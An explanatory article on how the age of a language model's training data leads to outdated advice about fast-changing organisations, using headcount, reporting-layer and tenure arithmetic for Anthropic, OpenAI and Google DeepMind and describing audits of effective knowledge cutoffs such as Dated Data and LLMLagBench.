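# Training-data age and language models' advice on fast-changing organisations

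## What a language model knows about an organisation, and as of when

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a vast collection of existing text, such as web pages, books, news and code. At some date the developer stops adding to the collection, but people use the finished model for months or years afterwards. Some of them ask about organisations, which keep hiring, promoting and reorganising during that time. The model can therefore accurately describe a company or government agency as it was two years ago, and base its advice on that description, without indicating that the information is old.

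Suppose a new hire at a fast-growing software company asks an assistant how to get a $40,000 supplier contract approved. The assistant might tell them to write a one-page proposal and take it to their manager, who will raise it with the director of the department. It might add that the vice-president signs above a certain sum and that procurement checks the terms. This answer is made up, but the type is familiar.

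Nearly all of this procedural advice depends on facts that nobody stated. Placing a director between the manager and the vice-president implies a certain number of layers, or levels of the reporting hierarchy. Expecting the manager to have time to read proposals implies a moderate span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. The procurement team has to exist. If the assistant names the vice-president, the advice also depends on who holds the post. Most of these facts depend on headcount. If every manager has seven direct reports, three layers hold 1 + 7 + 49 = 57 people and four layers hold 400, so a company that grows past 400 has to add a layer or widen its spans. In a company of 57 people, the right advice may well be to ask the founder informally.

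### How the facts get into the model, and what comes from outside

During training, the model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that its model Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens. A corpus of that size contains thousands of sentences naming a well-known company's chief executive, and training on them makes the model favour that name in similar sentences. The procedure creates no dated entry that someone could later look up and overwrite. The weights stay fixed after training, and what the model can answer from them alone is called its parametric knowledge.

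Training data contains little about most employers. The approval rules of a 300-person firm have probably never appeared on a public page, so a model that answers from its weights describes what similar firms usually do, or did when people wrote about them.

Everything more specific or more recent has to be in the prompt. The developer supplies some of it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps begin every conversation with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's first message), which provides information including the current date. This prompt does not apply to the API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products, so a firm that builds an in-house assistant that way must supply the date itself. For Opus 5, Anthropic also added a notice about some events later than the training data, and wrote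 that Claude knows about them "only from this notice".

Other material comes through retrieval, which means fetching documents and adding them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. OpenAI's developer page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 and lists web search and file search separately, as tools. The cutoff applies to the model's weights. The tools can bring in a page from this morning or the employer's own staff directory, but only if somebody has connected them and the model uses them. The staff directory is a much better source for the new hire's question, because it was never public and it changes on the day a reporting line does.

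### Cutoffs, and the delays that add up

A model's reported cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Its effective cutoff on a subject is the date that its answers on that subject actually reflect. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) drew this distinction and gave the example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. The paper found large gaps between reported and effective cutoffs in a variety of models.

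Developers now acknowledge in their own documentation that a model's knowledge may not be equally current in every domain. The model card (a short technical description) for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026, but the company warns that in some domains users may find the model's knowledge "limited to January 2025", fourteen months earlier. The card does not identify the domains. Anthropic defines two dates in its developer documentation, a training data cutoff and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff" up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 these were July 2025 and January 2025. A spring 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* listed one model with a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of August 2025. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the developer's own estimate of something close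 to an effective cutoff, though a single date for all subjects is necessarily crude.

A model can get a fact wrong even when the fact dates from well before its training cutoff. The software developer Simon Willison compared successive Claude system prompts and noticed that the one for version 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without that line, he explained, the model's answers would deny this, partly because its training data contained so much about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the data for both 4.6 models, seven months after the inauguration.

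Knowledge age is the time between a model's effective cutoff on a subject and the day somebody asks about it. Several delays contribute to it.

Events take time to reach print. A newspaper covers a change of chief executive the same day, but a new headcount may not appear until the annual report, and a change in how companies organise themselves may take years to reach a textbook.

Published text then takes time to reach the training data, and some of it arrives in an old version. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a plain-language account of the *Dated Data* work from the research institute Ai2, gives two reasons. A recent crawl of the web still contains outdated pages, and deduplication, which removes repeated or nearly repeated text, can obscure which version of a document survives. For example, two versions of a company's "About us" page that differ only in the number of employees are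 near-duplicates. For Opus 5, Anthropic's public summary describes datasets with varying cutoff dates, a crawl that ran from March 2024 to July 2026, and some text from printed works. These delays make the effective cutoff earlier than the reported one.

A model is released some time after its training cutoff. The table takes cutoffs and release dates from the developers' pages, except for the release dates of the two older models, which come from *LLMLagBench* (2025), an audit of model cutoffs.

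| Model | Reported cutoff | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 (model card) | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 |

The final period runs from release to the day of use and has no upper limit. Claude Opus 3 was still listed on Anthropic's help page in June 2026, thirty-four months after its training data ended. On an earlier version of the page, Anthropic said it would soon remove another model from the selector, which suggests that the list covers models people can still choose.

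The sum is simple:

knowledge age = (reported cutoff − effective cutoff) + (release − reported cutoff) + (day of use − release)

Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists the Gemini 3.8 Flash card with the date 2 September 2026, and the model's reported knowledge cutoff is March 2026. If a user asks about a subject in November 2026 and the model's knowledge of it stops in January 2025, that knowledge is 22 months old: 14 months from January 2025 to the reported cutoff, 6 from the cutoff to the card's date, and 2 from that date to the question. If the model's knowledge of the subject does run to March 2026, the first term is zero and the age is 8 months. A user who sees only the reported cutoff cannot tell which case applies.

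### Distribution shift and temporal misalignment

Machine-learning researchers treat this as a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the situation in which people use it. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adult speech may be used to transcribe children. When the difference arises because time has passed between training and use, researchers call it temporal misalignment.

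Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, distinguish two ways in which temporal misalignment can harm a model's performance. Under language shift, people start to use words and names that were rare or absent in the training text. Under task shift, the right output for a given input changes. The new hire's question, "who has to approve this?", is an example of task shift because the wording stays the same but the correct answer changes as the company triples in size. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate the two kinds of shift, which they think is hard to do in practice.

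They measured the loss in accuracy with classifiers built on GPT-2, an early language model. Over five years, the classifiers lost as much as 40 points of F1 (an accuracy score, here out of 100) at telling an American politician's party from a tweet, and as little as 1 point at predicting the rating that went with a restaurant review. The balance of parties in the tweets had changed as well as the language. In the 2015 data, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. Neither task involves organisation charts, and the models are small and old, so the figures should not be applied to an assistant of 2026. But the difference between the tasks shows that how fast a model becomes outdated depends heavily on what it is used for.

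### Numbers, relations and norms

Organisational knowledge ages unevenly too, and it helps to ask what sort of thing has gone out of date.

A model's figure for a company's headcount can be slightly or badly out of date. If the figure is 1,000 and the company now employs 1,100 people, the difference will affect hardly any decisions. If it employs 3,000, it has probably added management layers and departments that are missing from the model's training data. If the company has only grown, the model's old figure will be too low.

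Who reports to whom, who holds which post and which team belongs to which division are relations that change on particular days rather than gradually. On 5 August 2026, Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported a major restructuring at Google's AI laboratory. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026), Hassabis, chief executive since 2010, became chairman, a post the laboratory had not traditionally had as a separate role. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and would report directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google had also recently disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure program. The laboratory's own Gemini 3.8 Flash appeared about four weeks later with a reported training cutoff in March, so unless its training included later text,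 it would still name Hassabis as the laboratory's chief executive when answering from its weights.

Names of units can change just as abruptly. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A user advised to contact the agency under its old name would probably still reach it, whereas a user advised to contact the AlphaFold team would not reach that team.

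A norm is a general belief about how things should be, such as that a manager can handle about seven people or that a company of 200 needs a head of human resources. Norms are the hardest of these to check. No register lists the correct value, no announcement marks the day a norm stopped being sensible, and people may reasonably disagree about whether it has. Norms also tend to appear in answers to questions that weren't about them. The new hire didn't ask how many signatures a contract should need, but the assistant's reply includes a view on it that may come from decades of management writing. Retrieval helps less with norms than with numbers and relations, because an assistant that has just read the current headcount in the staff directory can still apply a rule of thumb from a time when companies of that size worked differently.

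### Stale or invented, fact or advice

A model that names Hassabis as DeepMind's chief executive in November 2026 gives a stale answer, one that used to be true. If it names somebody who never held the post, it has invented, or "hallucinated", the answer. Many tests do not separate these two errors. For example, Anthropic measured how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 makes things up by asking it factual questions on 41 subjects, without letting it look anything up, and marking each answer right, wrong or declined. Stale and invented answers both count as wrong on such a scale.

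A user who checks an invented name will usually find nothing to support it, but one who checks an outdated name may find sixteen years of articles that do, and has to notice their dates. An outdated answer also shows that the model learned the subject properly but lacks newer information.

A wrong fact does not always lead to wrong advice. If the assistant uses a headcount of 400 for a company that has 1,200 people, but tells the new hire to write down the cost and ask the manager who approves that amount, the error does no harm. If it tells the new hire to send the proposal directly to a vice-president who moved to another division in the spring, the new hire loses a week because of a similar error. Advice can also fail when all its facts are current, because the norm that connects them to the recommendation does not suit the company.

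Accuracy on facts is therefore only indirect evidence about advice. A more direct test would be to give a model the same request twice, once with the old headcount and reporting lines in the prompt and once with the current ones, and see whether the recommended route changes. If it does not, the age of those facts made no difference to the advice, although the advice may still be wrong for other reasons.

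## How far an organisation moves while the model stands still

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Both figures come from the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least 82% of the September 2026 staff were therefore not employed there twenty-one months earlier. If a model's knowledge of the company stops in December 2024, it covers only the period before most of those staff joined.

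Very few employers grow this fast, so Anthropic is roughly the worst case rather than a typical one. It is still a useful example because outsiders published many estimates of its size before the company published its own, so the two can now be compared.

### Counts that disagree and counts that stay online

The filing gives the best public count because it has an exact date and the company answers to its investors for errors in it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, also takes a headcount of about 5,300 from the filing, along with revenue of $35 billion over the previous twelve months. That works out to $6.6 million per employee, which matches the figure Anthropic reported.

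Until that autumn, the only sources for Anthropic's headcount were the press and data vendors. In about December 2023, Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter published by The Information, that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 that year. The Information's organisation chart of Anthropic, last updated on 18 May 2026, gives around 3,000 employees, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. Fortune (2025) put the company at around 500 in late 2023 and about 2,300 in December 2025. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, publishes quarterly estimates that are higher than all of these.

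| Date | Registration statement | Workforce-data estimate | Press and other pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2023 | – | 447 | 85 |
| End of 2023 | – | 729 | 300 or 500 |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 1,341 | 950 (in November) |
| September 2025 | about 1,960 | 2,467 | – |
| December 2025 | – | 3,134 | 2,300 |
| May or June 2026 | – | 4,747 | 3,000 or 2,500 |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | – | – |

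Two of these numbers are calculated from other figures. The 447 is Revelio Labs' count for late 2023 minus the growth it reports for the preceding year. The 1,960 is based on the filing. IBTimes UK reports that headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, and 5,300 divided by 2.7 is 1,963.

Whether headcount at the end of 2023 was 300 or 500 makes a considerable difference to the following year's growth rate. The lower figure has better support. Guo, Ao and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropic*, a long company profile, that in November 2024 chief executive Dario Amodei described growth from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year. His figure of 950 is close to the 940 in the filing. Pasricha and The Information probably rely on the same reporting, so they don't count as two further sources.

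The vendor's estimate was 43% above the filing at the end of 2024 and 26% above it in September 2025. An outside estimate may not cover the same people as a payroll. Because the gap shrank, a growth rate calculated from the vendor's estimates is also too low.

Old counts stay on the web beside new ones. In a profile updated on 6 February 2026, Guo and colleagues write that the company "has 1,097 employees" as of 2025. *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation*, a guide for traders from the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, lists 2,500 employees next to a company valuation from May 2026. Even a correct figure can mislead if its date is too coarse. Revelio Labs' own series rose from 1,611 in the first quarter of 2025 to 3,134 in the last. Its page gives both 1,929, the second-quarter figure, and 3,134, the year-end figure, as the number of employees "in 2025". Without the table below the text,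 a reader can't tell which part of the year each figure describes.

Better staff counts are coming for Anthropic. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 and expected trading to begin the next day. Listed American companies file annual reports, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, already uses as its source for staff counts at Nvidia, Google, Apple and Meta. One count a year is still sparse for a company whose staff grows by a factor of 2.7 in that time.

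OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), so the public will still have to learn its headcount from journalists. Pasricha reported 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 by the end of that year. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that the company intended to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. The 8,000 figure is a target. A page that repeats it without the word "plans" presents it as an actual headcount, which OpenAI may never have had, and a model trained on that page would then give a false figure that readers could mistake for an outdated one.

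### What each month of delay costs

Suppose a headcount grows at a constant rate g per month, compounding continuously. After d months it has multiplied by e^(gd), where e is about 2.718. If d is the knowledge age, then

true size ÷ remembered size = e^(gd)

and two dated counts are enough to find g, since g = ln(later count ÷ earlier count) ÷ months between them. For the filing that is ln(5,300 ÷ 940) ÷ 21 = 1.73 ÷ 21, or 0.082 a month. After 12 months the remembered figure is too small by a factor of 2.7, and after 18 months by a factor of 4.4.

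| Series | Counts | Months | g per month | Factor after 12 months | Factor after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, registration statement | 940 to 5,300 | 21 | 0.082 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic, organisation chart | 300 to 3,000 | 29 | 0.079 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic, workforce-data estimate | 729 to 4,747 | 30 | 0.062 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI, press reports | 770 to 4,500 | 27 | 0.065 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
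| A firm that grows 10% a year | – | – | 0.008 | 1.1 | 1.15 |

Each row is meant to use a single counting method. Combining the press figure of 300 for December 2023 with the Revelio Labs figure of 4,747 for June 2026 would raise the growth rate to 0.092 and the factors to 3.0 and 5.2, but part of that growth would come only from the difference between the two counting methods.

Constant growth is a strong assumption, but the filing allows a rough check for Anthropic. The company grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 1,960 in September 2025, a rate of 0.082 a month. Over the next twelve months the rate was 0.083. During 2024 it was higher, at about 0.095, if the figure of 300 is right. OpenAI's hiring plan for 2026 is also consistent with its past growth. Going from 4,500 to 8,000 employees in a little over nine months requires a rate of about 0.062 a month, close to the company's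 rate since 2023.

In the worked example for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model's knowledge in November 2026 could be 8 or 22 months old, depending on the subject. For a company growing like Anthropic, the model's headcount figure would be too low by a factor of 1.9 at 8 months and 6.1 at 22 months. Finding out how often such gaps occur requires audits of effective cutoffs.

If g is known, the formula can also be used to date a published count by finding when the company was that size. On the curve through the filing's two numbers, Anthropic reached 1,097 employees in late February 2025, so the figure in the profile by Guo and colleagues was more than eleven months old on the day the profile was updated, when the true number was about 2,800. The Information's 3,000 corresponds to early March 2026, about ten weeks before the chart was updated. BitMEX's 2,500 corresponds to the last days of 2025,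 at least four months before the valuation printed beside it. These dates are approximate (rounding a count by 10% moves its date by about five weeks), but each count was older than the page it appeared on. Epoch AI warns in its notes on the data that a staff count a newspaper reports today may be a number the reporter's source obtained months ago. Such pages can also mislead an assistant that searches the web and trusts the date at the top of the page.

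Epoch AI fills in missing months by assuming that staff numbers kept growing at the average rate of the previous six. A model or a careful user could try the same with a remembered headcount. Suppose someone knew at the end of 2024 that Anthropic had grown from 300 to 940 people in a year. Extending that rate to September 2026 gives about 6,900 people, which is 31% too many, while leaving the figure at 940 is 82% too few. Projection is clearly better here, but it requires knowing the current date, and it would have badly overestimated the headcount of a company that had stopped hiring.

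Organisations that shrink tend to do so suddenly. Elon Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had cut Twitter's staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, less than six months after buying the company. A model trained on text from the summer of 2022 would have overstated the company's size more than fivefold, and projecting from earlier growth would have made the error larger. When a company has grown, a model's old knowledge of it lacks some departments, but after a cut this large it includes departments that no longer exist, so a user may follow the model's advice and write to an inbox that nobody reads.

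### Layers hardly move, but the managers in them do

Headcount is the fastest-moving of the numbers that describe an organisation's shape. The number of layers moves much more slowly, because each new layer can hold many times as many people as the one above it. A complete tree, in which every manager has s direct reports and there are L layers below the top person, holds

1 + s + s² + … + s^L = (s^(L+1) − 1) ÷ (s − 1)

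people. With a span of eight, two layers below the top are enough for 73 people, three for 585, four for 4,681 and five for 37,449. An Anthropic of 300 people would need three. At 940 it would need four, and at 3,000 still four, although the headcount had more than tripled. The 5,300 of September 2026 just spill over into a fifth.

A growing company needs another layer each time its headcount multiplies by about s, which takes ln(s) ÷ g months. With a span of eight, that is 25 months at Anthropic's rate and nearly 22 years at 10% a year. We can use this to estimate roughly how often an old headcount implies the wrong depth. If the company is equally likely to be at any point between one new layer and the next (measured on a logarithmic scale), the chance that it has passed a boundary in d months is gd ÷ ln(s), as long as that is below one. For knowledge 18 months old, the chance is 71% at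 Anthropic's rate and 7% at 10% a year. In these examples, the implied depth is off by at most one layer.

Real hierarchies are not complete trees, and headcount does not determine their shape. A company of 5,300 could have three layers below the top with seventeen reports per manager, four with 8.3, or five with 5.3. All three are possible in practice, so a model with the exact current headcount could still be wrong about how many approvals are needed between the new hire and the vice-president.

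Companies also change their spans of control without growing. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, in *The Flattening Firm* (2006), studied more than 300 large American companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. More managers came to report directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from the heads of divisions. This happened over more than a decade, so a model with knowledge two years old would have missed little of it. Deliberate changes happen faster. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that each main organisation was to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025.

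In an organisation with a span of eight, a 15% increase in the ratio of individual contributors to managers gives each remaining manager about one more direct report. A span of eight means about seven individual contributors for every manager. Raising seven by 15% gives about eight, and therefore a span of nine. A rule of thumb that managers have "seven to ten reports" would still hold, but a model without information about the change would be less useful to a user whose own manager lost their post in it.

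By the same arithmetic, growth adds many managers but few layers. Everyone except the top person reports to a manager, so if each manager has s reports, the number of managers is (headcount − 1) ÷ s. With a span of eight, Anthropic would have had about 117 managers at the end of 2024 and 662 in September 2026. At least 545 of the 662 management posts would have been new, while the number of layers would have risen by only one. An assistant with outdated information might describe the general route of a request quite well (your manager, then the director) but be unable to identify which team now handles it.

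### Names change on particular days

A post changes hands on a single day, so we use a probability instead of a growth rate to describe how knowledge of its holder goes out of date. The simplest assumption is that the holder is equally likely to leave in any month, however long they have been there. Tenures then follow an exponential distribution. If the mean tenure is m months, the chance that a remembered name is still right after d months is e^(−d/m).

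If people stay in a post for a mean of 24 months, the probability that a name is still right after 18 months is e^(−0.75), or 0.47. Advice often needs several names at once. The probability that all of them are still right is 0.11 for three names in a chain of approval and 0.0006 for ten names. The Information's chart of Anthropic shows 64 people in management, on the board and in an oversight body. If their posts turned over at this rate, about 14 of the 64 names would be out of date six months after the update in May.

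OpenAI had a good deal of such turnover in 2026. Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, left after nine months, according to ynet's *רגע לפני הנפקת הענק*, an Israeli news report from August. Financial Express's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* names Dali Rajic as her successor. If a model's training data about the company ended in September 2025, it would include nothing about Dresser's tenure, however much was written at the time. If the model were asked about the post a year later, its answer would be two holders out of date.

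ynet lists other departures from the same period, among them the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, after eight years, and the chief marketing officer. At the end of July the company also dissolved its preparedness team and divided the work of assessing risks among senior people in existing groups. So a unit can vanish from a company that is hiring by the thousand, and a larger remembered headcount would not have revealed it.

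A single mean tenure does not describe everyone, as Lightcap's eight years show. If every post turned over with a mean of 24 months, only about 2% of people would stay that long. Dresser's nine months would be unremarkable, since nearly a third would leave by then. Founders and long-serving executives clearly belong to a different population from the rest. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021, while its head of product, as Guo and colleagues recount, arrived in May 2024 and moved to another team in January 2026. The new head of product, Ami Vora, had joined the company only a month earlier. A user can reasonably trust an old answer about a founder more than one about the head of sales.

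A second weakness of the calculation for several names is that it treats departures as independent. In practice a new chief executive or a reorganisation removes several people together, which makes it more likely both that all ten names are still right and that most of them are wrong. If all ten people always left on the same day, the chance that the whole list survived 18 months would be 0.47, the same as for one name. For real organisations the chance lies between 0.0006, the figure for independent departures, and 0.47. Where it lies depends on whether a reorganisation has happened since the cutoff, which the model's weights don't record.

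Growing organisations create new posts. Anthropic appointed its first chief financial officer in May 2024 and its first chief commercial officer in 2025, according to Guo and colleagues. A model whose training data predates a post cannot give an outdated name for it. It may respond that it has no information, or name the person who used to handle such matters, which can be useful if that person is still there.

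For an ordinary employer, names are probably the first thing a model gets wrong. If a firm grows by 10% a year and mean tenure in its senior posts is 24 months, then after 18 months a remembered headcount is 13% too low, which would affect few decisions. The number of layers it implies has a 7% chance of being wrong, while the remembered name of any given senior post-holder has a 53% chance.

### How many people a task needs

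A model may know the right headcount and names and still give poor advice about staffing because the amount of work one person does has changed. Anthropic claims a large change of this kind in its IPO prospectus. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In September, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year.

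These numbers need some care because a company that is selling shares wants to look productive. The volume of code is also a weak measure of work done, particularly when a program that produces code with little effort writes most of it. Nothing in the prospectus figures shows that 45 times as much code meant 45 times as many finished tasks, or that one engineer could now do a project that took forty-five in 2024. Revenue grew about thirteenfold while headcount grew 2.7-fold, but revenue per employee rises with prices and demand as well as with output. A company could achieve the same by selling a popular product without changing how its engineers work.

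A much smaller change would still matter for advice. Suppose an engineer with current tools does twice as much as one did in 2024. A user asks how many people to hire for a new internal system, and the assistant, following text written before the change, recommends eight where four would do. The assistant then overestimates the team needed as well as underestimating the company's headcount. For a question such as "what share of our engineers should work on this?", the two errors multiply. Eight people out of the outdated headcount of 300 are 2.7% of the company, while four out of the actual 1,300 are 0.3%.

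### The weight of older text

The calculations so far assume that the model has learned the organisation as it was at the effective cutoff. But the training data also includes older text, from when the organisation was smaller. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much smaller.

Suppose the number of documents about a company grows at a rate r per month up to the cutoff, while its headcount grows at g. Suppose too that each document gives the headcount on the day of writing. Going back u months from the cutoff, the flow of documents is smaller by a factor of e^(−ru) and the headcount in them by a factor of e^(−gu). Averaging the headcount over all the documents gives

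average size in the text = size at the cutoff × r ÷ (r + g)

If coverage of the company doubles every year, r is 0.058. With Anthropic's g of 0.082, the fraction is 0.41, so if a company has 1,000 people at the cutoff, the average document describes it as having about 410. About 61% of the documents date from when the company was less than half its size at the cutoff. If coverage grows as fast as headcount, the fraction is one half. The average comes close to the latest figure only when coverage grows much faster than the company. For the firm that grows at 10% a year, the fraction is 0.88 if coverage doubles every year, so the effect is minor.

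The delay after the cutoff adds to this gap. Twelve months later, the company that had 1,000 employees at the cutoff has about 2,700, six and a half times the average in the training text.

This illustrates the pull of old text, but a model does not answer by averaging the headcounts it has read. A date in the question, or a figure repeated on thousands of pages, can affect the answer far more than the mean. Experiments on models' internal workings test whether the older fact does tend to prevail. The illustration also assumes that documents are up to date when they appear, but the profile with 1,097 employees was not. Pages that copy old counts would lower the average further. However, developers choose and filter their training data, and favouring recent pages would in effect raise r.

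Old text should influence a model more on norms than on headcount. People have written about how to run a 500-person company for many decades, and the amount they write has little reason to grow with any one company, so r is small. Text about how such companies work with current AI tools can only be a few years old. The formula does not apply directly, because a norm is not a number that grows exponentially, but the imbalance between old and new documents is similar.

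### When the error reaches the advice

In the example of the new hire with the $40,000 contract, the model's training data might describe a company of 300 people. If that data is 18 months old and the company has grown at Anthropic's rate, the company now employs about 1,320. The kind of error this causes depends on the question.

Some advice does not depend on the organisation's size. Advice on laying out the one-page proposal or comparing two suppliers' prices is the same at 300 people and at 1,320, as is the suggestion to begin with one's own manager.

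Other answers multiply by headcount, so they are wrong by the same factor as the headcount. If the contract is for training that costs $130 a head, the $40,000 would just about cover everyone in the 300-person company in the training data. The real bill, for 1,320 people, would be about $172,000, which might need a different approver. Answers about informal contact are even more sensitive to headcount, because 300 people form 44,850 possible pairs and 1,320 people form about 870,000, nineteen times as many. "Ask around, somebody will know who handles this" is decent advice in a company of 300 but may waste a week in one of 1,320.

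Most organisational advice, however, changes in steps, because it depends on whether a company has a procurement team, requires a second signature above some amount, employs a lawyer or has a layer of directors. A stale headcount harms such advice only if a threshold lies between the old figure and the true one. Many thresholds could lie between 300 and 1,320 people. On the tree with a span of eight, for example, a fourth layer below the top appears after 585 people. A model that uses the old figure of 300 and places three layers under the chief executive would leave out one person whose approval the new hire may need. If the company had instead grown by the same factor from 600 to 2,640, the tree would have had four layers below the top throughout.

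A few thresholds are exact because a law sets them. Private employers in Great Britain must publish figures on their gender pay gap once they have 250 employees. A company with 200 employees that grows at Anthropic's rate reaches that number in less than three months, which is shorter than the gap between many models' training cutoff and their release. At 10% a year, it takes 28 months. Most thresholds, though, are matters of judgement. One firm hires its first procurement specialist at 150 people and another at 600. A model cannot tell from headcount alone, even a current one, whether a firm has such a post, so a careful assistant would ask.

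The two mistakes also differ in how serious they are. If the company has grown and the assistant assumes it is smaller than it is, it may tell the new hire to skip a step that exists, such as a security review, and the contract may have to be undone after signing. If layoffs have shrunk the company and the assistant assumes it is larger, the user usually goes looking for a department that doesn't exist, and the first colleague they ask will correct the mistake. For fast-growing employers, the more serious mistake is therefore also the more likely one.

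The discussion above is reasoning about what correct advice would require at each size, not a measurement of what models recommend. The better a model tailors its advice to an organisation, the more that advice depends on an up-to-date figure for the organisation's size.

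## Audits of how old a model's knowledge is

The size of these errors depends on how old a model's knowledge is, and developers publish only rough dates for it. Outsiders can estimate its age themselves by testing the model on material they can date.

### Matching a model to dated pages

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues estimated the age of models' knowledge by measuring how well the models predicted the text of successive versions of Wikipedia pages, rather than by asking them questions. They chose 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages and collected the version of each that was online in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.

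Their measure was perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it also assigns one to each token that actually appears on a page. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Suppose a company's page listed a headcount of 300 in 2023 and 940 in 2024, with no other change. A model that has mostly seen the older page will give "300" the higher probability, so the 2023 version will have the lower perplexity.

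The curve for a single page is erratic, for instance because the page redirected readers elsewhere for a month. Cheng and colleagues therefore took the first 512 tokens of every page, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values in each month and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The dip can be shallow, so they advise treating the cutoff as a spread of dates. The result held when they used 100 pages instead of 5,000, but the curves became less consistent with 50. Small and large versions of the same model gave the same date.

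The method gives the right answer where the answer is known. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, and their curves dip at that month. RedPajama's training data, by contrast, includes a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but page versions from mid-2019 fit the model best. A firm that grew by 10% a year between those dates would be about 30% smaller on the pages that fit the model best than on the newest pages in its training data.

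To find out why, the researchers searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for text that closely resembled their Wikipedia pages, and matched each result to the monthly version it most resembled. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions from before 2023. They traced this to old copies of pages in newer crawls and to imperfect deduplication.

Developers add recent crawls to make a model more current, but a crawl from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, because other sites copy the articles and never update them. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site and used crawls up to February 2023, yet the model best fitted the versions of Wikipedia pages from around January 2020. Similarly, a company can correct the headcount on its own website while dozens of business directories still list the old one.

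Deduplication missed many of the old copies. Two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty survived in FalconRW's data because their reference numbers differed, and one article about the actor Adam Sandler appeared ten times in RedPajama's. Each surviving copy adds weight to an old version, whereas the official Wikipedia copy usually appears once. Thorough deduplication does not always help. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, the sharp dip at March 2020 had gone and the effective cutoff was earlier, because deduplication had removed the extra copies that the Pile's makers had included on purpose. The effective cutoff depends on which version appears most often after the cleaning.

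The method requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and open training data to confirm the explanation. Cheng and colleagues also tested models whose training data is secret and found early cutoffs for Llama 2 and Mistral. Marone told Ai2, however, that the team could not verify those findings as it could for the open model Olmo.

A model's good fit to a page from 2019 also does not establish how it will answer questions in 2023, so an auditor has to question it directly. RedPajama could have learned from a newer copy of the page that a company had changed its chief executive and still fit the older copy better overall.

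### Asking about dated events

Piotr Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz built *LLMLagBench* to test how old a model's knowledge is. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and kept the 1,713 that a person could not have answered before the event. For example, they kept a question about the date on which Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive, but rejected one about the date of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral.

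Each tested model answered all the questions, about seven for every week, and was told to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A second model compared each answer with the correct one and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

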